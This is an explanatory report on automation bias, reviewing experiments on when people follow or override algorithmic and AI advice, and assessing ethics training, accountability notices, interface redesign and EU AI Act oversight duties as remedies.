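Wrong advice misled the tutors less than it misled the online workers, but right advice also helped the tutors less. Since the AI was usually right, the tutors did worse overall, and both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation. At these error rates, the tutors would have done better than the online workers only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

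The tutors were no better than the online workers at judging praise on their own. Their training may have made them more confident in their judgement without making it more accurate, at least on this task. The cadets and the experienced radiologists, by contrast, seem to have been more skilled as well as more resistant. Age could also explain the difference between the tutors, who were 22 on average, and the online workers, who were 39.

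An ethics course could have the same effect if it left students overconfident, as training in responsible research sometimes does. They might then reject advice that is better than their own first judgment.

### Dutch civil servants after the benefits scandal

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions similar to the benefits officer's. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers said the score was 95% accurate and came from either an algorithm or human experts. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to follow.

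The first two experiments tested ordinary citizens and the third tested 1,345 civil servants. In the second and third, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. They were testing for what they call selective adherence, where people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For this comparison, they included only participants of Dutch descent.

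| Share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | Score from algorithm | Score from human experts | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Most people in every group chose to dismiss the teacher whose written evaluation was worst. They saw that evaluation beside the score, whereas a busy official might have to search a file for it. The figures also do not show that overriding the score was right. If the score really was 95% accurate, many participants may have been wrong to override it.

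The citizens in the second experiment followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, while the civil servants followed it less often. Unlike the citizens, the civil servants were also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm.

Between the second and third experiments, a scandal brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that considered nationality, among other factors, to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. Officials reviewed the selected applications by hand and wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with a migration background. They demanded repayments, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021, and the experiment with civil servants began in early February.

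The officials in the scandal were supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The officials' professional duty to treat citizens equally did not prevent this.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal led to this result by making civil servants more aware of discrimination, particularly when it involves algorithms. They have some evidence for this. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the algorithm's score had about as much influence as the experts' (6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

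This supports the paper's account of why civil servants distrusted the algorithm, but it does less to explain why they treated the teacher with the Moroccan surname more favourably. They did so by a similar margin whether the score came from the algorithm or from human experts, so distrust of algorithms cannot be the reason. The scandal may, however, have made them more alert to discrimination of any kind.

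Civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced. The invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government, weeks after a national scandal about discrimination. The survey was anonymous, but people can try to give a respectable answer without quite realising it. Real awareness and a wish to look good would both lead them to favour the teacher with the Moroccan surname, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The difference would matter at work, because an official who only wants to look fair may behave differently when nobody seems to be studying discrimination.

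A third possibility is that professional training had taught the civil servants to overcome prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials, and because the scandal makes it harder to believe. But they did not test civil servants before the scandal, so they cannot rule it out. The civil servants were also older and more educated than the citizens in the second experiment.

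The bias may have been small to begin with. Among citizens, the bias against the teacher with the Moroccan surname amounts to about 14 extra people choosing to let her go. It was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). The civil servants' result was somewhat clearer (two-sided p = 0.020).

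Heightened awareness is still a plausible explanation, and an encouraging one for teachers, because they can teach students about a scandal. But studying a scandal in class may affect people less than seeing one in their own profession, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could not tell how long the effect would last. Researchers could repeat the experiment with civil servants who have joined since 2021, after randomly assigning half of them to study the benefits scandal in detail.

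## What decides whether people override a system at the moment of decision

An official who has studied the Dutch benefits scandal in detail can still approve an unfair recommendation when she is busy. She may not notice that it is unfair, or she may notice something odd but not make the effort to check it. She may feel that the program is responsible for the decision, or find it convenient to let the program take the blame. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, and teaching seems better suited to some than to others.

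### Noticing the bias

In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, most of the 130 people who saw biased scores did not report the bias, although it was fairly easy to spot. The simulated algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names and photographs about ten points out of 100 lower than equally qualified German applicants shown on the same screen, and no Turkish applicant reached the final selection.

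When the researchers asked whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores said yes, but so did 15 of the 130 who had seen unbiased scores. If a similar share of the first group would have said yes whatever they saw, only about a third of that group detected the bias. Fewer would probably notice it at work, where nobody asks recruiters about it.

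Participants still undid part of the bias. Compared with people who saw unbiased scores, they moved the Turkish applicants' scores up and the matched German applicants' scores down by about two points each on average, closing roughly four points of the ten-point gap. Yet people who made larger changes were no more likely to report the bias, so many may have corrected scores that looked wrong without noticing what the errors had in common. A recruiter who does this helps the applicant but has no reason to warn anyone about the software.

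Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people noticed the bias less often, though these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. People who noticed the bias also had a lower opinion of algorithms in general. Perhaps sceptical people look harder for faults, or perhaps finding one fault makes people sceptical of every system. If the second explanation is right, teaching people to notice bias might also lead them to reject good advice from other systems.

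Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that future users of such systems could work through a scenario like theirs to become more alert to bias. In a similar study, later interviews suggested that the exercise had made participants reflect. Neither study tested whether people then found the bias in a different system, but this kind of practice is reasonable to teach. Noticing an unfair pattern is close to what Rest called moral sensitivity, and most ethics courses offer little direct practice in it.

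People cannot detect some biases by looking at individual cases, however well trained they are. The experiment put equally qualified applicants side by side, which rarely happens with real applications. Suppose a program takes ten points off every applicant with a foreign name, while scores also vary by 30 points for legitimate reasons. A recruiter who reads one file at a time cannot tell whether a score of 62 should have been 72, but someone who compares several hundred scores can. A course could teach recruiters to ask whether anyone has made that comparison, but not to detect the bias from a single file.

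### When an answer is already on the screen

A person who suspects that a recommendation is wrong but doesn't know the right answer can say "I don't know" and ask for another document or a second opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe in writing, and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost all the questions wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save time. In the first four experiments, participants with AI access could choose whether to ask for advice,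 and in the last it appeared automatically. In the final three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
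| Second | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants with access to the AI gave about 30 fewer "I don't know" answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 fewer correct answers. Some people must have given up answers they knew, or could have guessed, for the AI's wrong ones. They were also more confident with the AI. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with it and 30 without it.

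People resisted the AI more when money was at stake, so they were able to resist it more than they did when nothing depended on their answers. Payment raised accuracy among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points in each experiment, from a very low level. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake asked it less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment. A news report, The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, concludes that payment barely helped, but this is fair only for "I don't know" answers, which rose by at most six percentage points among people with the AI.

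Even so, resisting the AI too little was expensive. In the fourth experiment, the percentages imply that paid participants with the AI lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it. The basic fee for taking part was 30 pence.

Saving effort is a plausible explanation, because typing an answer already on the screen is easier than searching one's memory. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that people may trust the AI, or that a fluent answer may suppress the feeling of uncertainty that would normally make them pause. They did not record whether participants who rejected the advice had looked the answer up elsewhere.

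An ethics course might give people a reason other than money to care about being right. A benefits officer who has thought about what an eviction does to a family has more at stake than someone answering questions about a cartoon turtle. The effect of payment suggests that such reasons could help a little but would leave most of the problem in place. Larger stakes might do more. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test ethics teaching, and they name AI literacy as something still to test.

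Removing the AI's answer had a much larger effect than paying people to resist it. In the fourth experiment, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with the AI. Among paid participants without the AI, the share was 41%. But the AI in these experiments was nearly always wrong. If an agency removed a program that was right 80% of the time, its officers would say "I don't know" more often and might also make more mistakes.

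### Feeling responsible and being told so

People who share a task with a machine may feel that the machine is partly responsible for the result, much as members of a group each leave the work to the others. One remedy is to make the person clearly responsible. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier evidence for this, including a flight-simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). In that study, making participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, and these participants checked the system's recommendations more often and made better decisions.

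*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Those whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

Experienced professionals responded differently. Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel more accountable in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, however, checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association for students and commercial pilots, possibly including some of the same people. The researchers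 found the pattern among the pilots only when they looked back through the data, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

Kupfer and colleagues tested the kind of notice an employer might issue. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors in its ratings for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors by opening the applicants' detail pages.

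One group read basic instructions for the dashboard. A second group also read a warning that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read the basic instructions and a notice that they were legally obliged to verify the ratings, were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
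|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job, of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job, of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. The warning about errors, which told people to check everything but not where to look, increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, people who had read it visited nearly twice as many detail pages as the group with basic instructions. For the second job, the significant increase was in time spent on transcripts of a chatbot's personality interviews, although the dashboard's errors were visible one level above them.

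People who had read the warning also rated their decisions more highly, even though their choices were no better. The higher rating was partly deserved, because two of its four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments. But an employer who asked staff only whether they felt they were choosing better people would conclude that the warning had worked.

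The experiment may have missed a real benefit because the task was too easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to judge them, so even the group with basic instructions may have felt quite responsible.

They offer another explanation, based on earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision but not when they had to answer for its outcome. This fits their own experiment only partly, because the notice told participants they would have to explain their reasoning. Still, the distinction is useful for an agency. An officer who is blamed whenever a claimant turns out to be a fraud is safest approving every suspension. The agency can make it risky to approve without reading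 by asking her which documents she read and why they did or did not change her mind.

Professional ethics teaching may be better suited to addressing weak responsibility than the other three failures. The pilots' results suggest that feeling responsible matters more than being told that one is, and professional education has traditionally aimed to develop that feeling. But none of these studies shows that a course can produce it. A session that only reminds officers that they are responsible would resemble Kupfer's notice, which did not work.

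### Letting the machine take the blame

A person can notice a problem, have time to check it and know that the decision is hers, but still prefer to leave it to the machine. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision software can become a "moral buffer" that lets users feel less responsible for what they do through it. Her main concern is military systems, but the idea also applies to a benefits officer who would rather not stop a family's rent money herself.

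Some people delegate because they stand to gain. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who could lie for money were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they decided for themselves. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) summarises these experiments, which were later published in *Nature* (2025).

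People were also less dishonest when they had to write explicit rules for the AI than when they could set it a general goal or choose the data it would learn from. Writing a rule that makes a machine report a false number is plainly telling it to lie, but someone who tells it to aim for profit can leave the lie unstated and use that vagueness as an excuse. A benefits agency that asks a supplier to "maximise savings" is in a similar position, because nobody has written down that innocent claimants should lose their rent money, even if that is one of the results.

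Other people want protection from blame, and Leib and colleagues tested whether following advice provides it. They collected advice, some written by people and some by AI, that encouraged either selfish or generous behaviour. Real decision-makers then acted selfishly or generously after reading human advice, AI advice or none. Other participants could spend some of their own money to punish the decision-makers.

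The evaluators punished selfish people less when those people had received selfish advice than when they had received none, and more when they had ignored generous advice. Punishment did not differ between advice from an AI and advice from a person, although the evaluators thought selfish people were more responsible when they had followed an AI.

This counts against the idea that machines are uniquely attractive scapegoats. Leib and colleagues also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for their decisions preferred human advisers to algorithms. A person who wants to shift blame may still choose a machine because it is always available and always gives a recommendation. An official may also have little choice, because her employer has already installed the program.

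The experiment measured punishment for selfishness, not for honest mistakes, and an officer who wrongly suspends a claimant usually gains nothing from it. But if her colleagues and managers judge her the same way, she will look worse if she overrode a recommendation to keep paying than if she followed a recommendation to stop. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk scores they doubted seem to have understood this.

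Teaching is likely to do least about people who delegate to a system to avoid blame, because they have made no error of reasoning that a teacher could point out. A course could still make the excuse harder to use by discussing how vague instructions let everyone avoid saying what the system will do. An agency can do more by changing the incentives. It could require managers to state how many wrongful suspensions they are willing to accept, and stop treating "the system recommended it" as a defence.

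### Deciding before seeing the advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Teaching changes only the users, but an agency can also change the task. A common proposal is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the system's output.

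*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways designers have tried to reduce over-reliance on AI, including delaying the recommendation, asking people to decide first, and making them engage with the AI's reasoning before they can finish. In an influential study, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such methods and found that they reduced over-reliance. Just showing people an explanation does not reliably reduce it, and can increase it by making people trust the AI more.

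Deciding first may also make the work more satisfying. Kupfer and colleagues cite a personnel selection study in which some people got an automated ranking before looking at the applicants' information and others got it afterwards. Those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable.

But people who decide before seeing the system's answer can still switch to it, as some of the pathology experts, Wolff's participants and the military cadets did in the experiments described earlier. Deciding first ensures that people have their own view, but they still need a reason to keep it when the system's answer is different.

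The procedure could also make people too stubborn, as writing down a gut reaction may have done with the Purdue students. An officer who suspects every claimant with a foreign name would commit herself to that suspicion before a fair program could correct it. Showing her the advice first might protect claimants better.

The new procedure also takes time. If an officer handles 40 flags a day and needs three more minutes to form her own judgement on each, it adds two hours to her day. Unless the agency hires more staff, officers will soon type "suspend" into the first box just to get the program's answer. The agency could limit the rule to decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as stopping rent money, and let officers see the advice at once in minor cases.

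Deciding first also leaves a record of what the officer thought before the program influenced her, an advantage the experiments did not set out to measure. An auditor can use that record to see how often she changed her mind, in which direction, and whether later investigations proved her right.

Adding a second person is a simpler change, but it seems to do little to reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which two-person crews were just as prone to it as people working alone. Requiring a second officer to sign a suspension may reassure managers without protecting the claimant much more, particularly if both officers see the program's recommendation before they read the file.

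A more promising approach is to make checking easier. Gao and colleagues report that explanations are more likely to reduce over-reliance when people find them easier than the task itself. If a fraud flag opened the file at the two bank deposits that triggered it, an officer could check the reason in seconds. This would reduce the effort of checking without relying on the officer to be unusually virtuous. But an officer who reads only those deposits may miss the employer's letter that explains them.

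### Ethical prompts and descriptions of an AI's values

Software can also prompt people to consider a moral question as they make a decision. *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* describes an experiment in which 34 people spent ten minutes building a model from data on mortgage applications. One version of the software displayed a notice when they chose to use a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, and later showed how the finished model reached its results. The other version reported only the model's performance.

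People who used the version with the notices included significantly fewer sensitive attributes, and their models had much smaller equal-opportunity gaps, which are differences between groups in how often a model approves people who deserve approval. Participants rated the two versions similarly for ease of use. Their views of what was morally acceptable did not differ significantly either, so the notices seem to have changed people's behavior without clearly changing their beliefs. But with only 34 people, the study could easily have missed a change in beliefs.

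The experiment cannot separate the effects of the notices from those of the explanations, because the same people received both. Its participants were also building a model, so they could respond to a notice by unticking a box, whereas an officer who sees a notice about unfairness still has to work out whether a particular flag is unfair. Even for builders, unticking the box may not be enough, because other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for race.

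There is some evidence that prompts also help users. Ren's prompt to reflect made students less likely to accept ChatGPT's wrong advice. But an officer who sees the same prompt 40 times a day will probably stop reading it, and no one in these studies used the software long enough to show how quickly that happens.

Gao and colleagues asked 149 adults in India and the United States to write two short texts on personal subjects, such as a favourite food or holiday, while an AI suggested words. Before writing, one group saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion, security and trust. The researchers made the chart by putting 15 questions from an international values survey to GPT-4o, at least ten times each. Another group saw the same chart with their own answers beside the AI's, and a control group saw no chart.

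People who saw only the AI's values relied on it 20% less on average, measured by the share of the final text that came from the AI. They also wrote more distinctive texts. The chart reduced reliance in both countries, although Indian participants generally relied on the AI more. The comparison with people's own values did not significantly reduce reliance, although Gao and colleagues had expected it to work even better.

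The intervention took little effort and did not interrupt people's writing, but it is less clear that it made them more discerning. Gao and colleagues checked the AI's suggestions against the values in the chart and found that most were neutral, so people who rejected only the suggestions that reflected those values would have had little to reject. The chart probably made people more inclined to use their own words in general, which is good for a personal story but not necessarily for a decision in which the system is usually right.

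A description of decision software's values would have to cover the choices that matter in that system. A benefits program could display a message that its designers set it to catch as many frauds as possible, and that one in five of the people it flags has done nothing wrong. Officers would then know something about the moral judgement built into the recommendation, but the program's owners may be reluctant to admit that judgement in public. A vague statement that the program "values fairness" could do harm by making officers trust it more.

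### Combining training with changes to the task

Teaching and redesign could support each other, because training can teach officers what to look for and a well-designed screen can remind them to look. Kupfer and colleagues' experiment combined the two in a small way by varying both the instructions and the dashboard. Some participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

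The change in design had little effect. People with the single score spent less time on the opening page, but they visited about as many other pages and chose equally good applicants. The researchers found no sign that either design made the warning or the notice work better. This is weak evidence against combining the two approaches, because the "training" was a paragraph of text and each of the six combinations had only about 15 people, too few to detect anything but a very large benefit from a particular pairing.

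In Skitka's training experiment, described earlier, the trained students performed better than those who only received a prompt to verify the system, according to Kupfer and colleagues' summary. This suggests that people respond better to a prompt when they understand why they should check, which would favour teaching before redesign. The experiment does not show how much a prompt would add for people who already have that understanding.

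The chart of an AI's values falls between education and redesign, because it teaches people a fact about the system but does so inside the software, just before they use it. A lesson's timing and its relevance to the decision may therefore matter more than whether it counts as education or redesign.

Kupfer and colleagues propose going further by planting deliberate errors in decision software and pointing them out when users miss them. Staff would practise on their own system, under their usual pressure, and learn at once what they had missed. The errors could include unjust recommendations as well as factual mistakes, so the exercise could also train moral attention. An agency would have to use copies of closed files so that no real claimant lost money because of a test. Its officers would also have to spend time on cases that need no decision, and it would have to keep the planted errors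 rare.

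## Whether education can work fast and widely enough

Practice on closed files or planted errors depends on an employer willing to organise it. Many people who place their hopes in education want broader teaching that would prepare whole populations, armies and workforces for advice from machines. They ask for quite different kinds of teaching, some of which would take much longer to deliver than others.

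### What Pope Leo asks of schools

The most ambitious request comes from Pope Leo XIV, who argues in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Church teaching, that education about AI has to include learning when not to use it. That means deciding whether to delegate a task before seeing the machine's answer, whereas people in most of the experiments described so far already had the answer in front of them.

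Leo worries that quick answers and summaries may destroy the desire to ask questions. He cites Plato's view that people learn the deepest things only after long effort and discussion with others. He also warns that a constant flow of information can replace research, reflection and discernment, and recommends silence, reading and in-depth study. The finding that people skipped more problems after AI help gives his worry some support, but nobody has shown that this effect lasts.

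Leo acknowledges that education is slow, calling it a long journey that needs patience, and he thinks AI is rapidly making curricula obsolete. He wants teachers to receive training throughout their careers, and complains that many governments have not yet paid for good schooling for everyone. He thinks schools should offer what the digital world cannot, such as time to learn together and relationships of trust, rather than try to match its pace. Cardinal Czerny (2026), in remarks on the encyclical, contrasts the gradual Industrial Revolution with a digital transition that sometimes leaps ahead within a few months, faster than education can absorb it.

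This may be a sound account of what schools are for, but it means that they cannot be the main protection for a claimant whose rent money depends on a program this year. Leo also asks legislators to set age limits and hold service providers accountable, so that families are not solely responsible for control.

### Training soldiers against automation bias

Governments have made a narrower request of armed forces. One of the ten measures that states endorsed in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is to train everyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can judge when to rely on it and reduce the risk of automation bias.

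The United States developed the declaration, which was unveiled at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By November, 32 states had endorsed it. Kahn and colleagues put the number at nearly 60 by October 2024. That is quick for diplomacy, but an endorsement is only a promise, and the declaration does not specify how long the training should last or how to check that it works.

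The declaration also warns against trusting a system too much, but not against wrongly rejecting its output. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Training that only warned crews against trusting their systems could make such mistakes more likely. The declaration partly guards against this by asking that personnel understand a system's capabilities as well as its limits.

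An army can reach its own people more easily than a school system can reach a population. West Point requires all its cadets to learn to work with AI. But a cadet who graduates this year may not approve major operations for decades, and armies are already using AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that American commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven targeting system to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Earlier, 20 people in an Army unit had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Officers who now make decisions with Maven have to learn on the job.

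### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, made AI literacy a legal duty from February 2025. Article 4 required providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work, to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the old and new wording together. Companies and public bodies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This weakens the duty, because the old wording required them to aim for a sufficient level of literacy.

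Governments took on new duties in exchange. The European Commission and the member states must support employers' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. A board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. The examples and objectives could matter more than the change in wording if they describe training that works, such as practice on real cases.

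The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, bases the change on reports from companies and other interested parties that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and on data indicating that it burdened smaller firms in particular. This complaint is reasonable from a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but much less convincing from an agency that uses software to decide whose benefits to stop.

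The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way, and awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It does not mention moral reasoning. An employer could teach staff that a fraud program makes mistakes without discussing whether it is fair to stop someone's rent money because the program flagged them. But Article 4 also requires employers to consider the people on whom they will use a system, which gives an agency a good reason to include that discussion.

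Neither version of Article 4 helps someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so no employer or other deployer has a duty to educate her. Most of the experiments on moral advice studied private dilemmas like this, which the duty does not cover. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### The duty to keep people in charge

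The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. Under Article 14, providers have to build these systems so that people can oversee them properly. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it when necessary. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires a stop button or something similar.

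Awareness is the weakest item on this list, because people who notice a system's mistakes may still follow it. An inspector would also struggle to verify awareness, because an officer might define automation bias correctly in a quiz and then approve 40 suspensions without opening a file.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises the same enforcement problem and a more basic objection. The Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and they argue that its focus on providers means it does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning, but only the agency using the system can decide how many files an officer must finish in a given time.

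For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Working in pairs seems to do little to reduce automation bias, but two people who check separately may do better if the second does not know what the first decided.

Employers have duties too. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, notes that overseers need enough training and authority, and that deployers must give them proper support. Authority matters as well as training because an officer who can recognise an unjust flag will still reject very few if each rejection needs three signatures.

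These stricter rules will arrive late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the Omnibus moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, partly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Regulation has also fallen behind in this case, although people who prefer it to education often assume it is quicker.

### A new curriculum and a new model

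A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT existed, graduated in 2026. In that time, ChatGPT went from giving verdicts on the bridge dilemma to declining to take a side, and OpenAI replaced its underlying model more than once. A course written about ChatGPT in her first year would have been out of date by her last. The legal duty to teach also changed before a typical class could have graduated under it, since the original version of Article 4 lasted about 18 months.

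A hypothetical timetable shows how long it might take to reach people through schools and universities. Suppose a country began in 2026, spent two years agreeing on a new curriculum and one year training teachers, and then taught it over a four-year degree. The first graduates would start work in 2033. If everyone takes the degree and works for 40 years, each graduating class would replace about 2.5% of the workforce. It would take eight classes, until 2040, to reach 20% of workers.

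Longer ethics courses have shown no clear advantage over one-term courses, so the country could teach the material in one term, starting with final-year students, and produce its first trained graduates in 2030. It would still take until 2037 to reach 20% of the workforce, because most of the delay comes from waiting for older workers to retire.

Training people who already have the job avoids this delay. An agency with 500 officers could teach two groups of 25 each week and finish in ten weeks. It could also revise the material whenever its supplier changed the software. But this training reaches only people whose employer provides it, and an employer that benefits from quick approvals may not want to.

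The content of a course affects how quickly it goes out of date. An officer who learns that the fraud program ignores employers' letters knows exactly where to look, but the warning becomes false once the supplier changes the program to read them. An officer who still believed it would then give the letters too much weight, because the flag would already reflect them. A general lesson, such as to hear the claimant first, remains true whatever the software does, but it is less useful for identifying wrong flags. Schools are better placed to teach general lessons, and employers to teach specific ones.

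### How long the effects last

If people forget a lesson within a month, they need it again every month, so teaching it quickly matters less. Researchers have seldom measured how long the effects of ethics education last for decisions made with AI. A test two days after a workshop reveals little about how an officer will make those decisions in their third year on the job.

Research on ethics teaching has followed people for longer, but usually with weaker measures. The best evidence on conduct is still the Riverside students' meat purchases over two months. But an officer's work may gradually undo what she learned, whereas the students' cafeteria did not make meat harder to refuse each week.

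Each time an officer checks a correct flag, she finds nothing wrong and, from her point of view, has wasted ten minutes. If the program is right 80% of the time, four of every five checks end this way. The more accurate the program is, the faster she may lose the habit of checking, although she will also have fewer mistakes to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

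Refresher sessions could restore the habit. Nobody knows how quickly the effect of a course fades, but if it halved every six months and each refresher fully restored it, an agency that repeated the course every four months would keep about 80% of the effect on average. Repeating it once a year would keep 54%, and a single course with no refresher would keep 14%, averaged over five years. A course taken once at age 20 would need very durable effects to protect anyone at 45.

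### An estimate of the total effect

A rough estimate of the overall effect of ethics education has to multiply the size of the effect by how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. In the West Point study, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer 57% less often than the public did (3.9% against 9.0%). That gap is a generous starting estimate of the size, because it credits training with the whole difference.

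Suppose people using a system make 90 errors per 1,000 recommendations because they follow bad advice. An education programme initially cuts these errors by 57% among the people it reaches, but it reaches 20% of users and half of its effect lasts. Total errors would then fall by 57% × 20% × 50%, or 5.7%, from 90 to about 85 per 1,000 recommendations.

The figure of 90 includes errors on both right and wrong recommendations. The result is similar for wrong recommendations alone. Based on estimates from Kahn's statistical model, and assuming the same reach and persistence, the number of wrong recommendations that people follow would fall from 182 per 1,000 to about 172.

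| Assumption changed | Cut when fresh | Users reached | Effect kept | Errors left, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 20% | 50% | 85 |
| Training explains only half of the West Point gap | 28.5% | 20% | 50% | 87 |
| One course and no refreshers for five years | 57% | 20% | 14% | 89 |
| The effect does not fade | 57% | 20% | 100% | 80 |
| Half of all users take the course | 57% | 50% | 50% | 77 |
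| All users take the course | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64 |
| All users take it and the effect does not fade | 57% | 100% | 100% | 39 |

Training more people could increase the benefit the most. Training everyone would multiply it by five, while making the effect last fully would only double it. Even if everyone were trained and half the effect lasted, people would still make more than two-thirds of the original errors.

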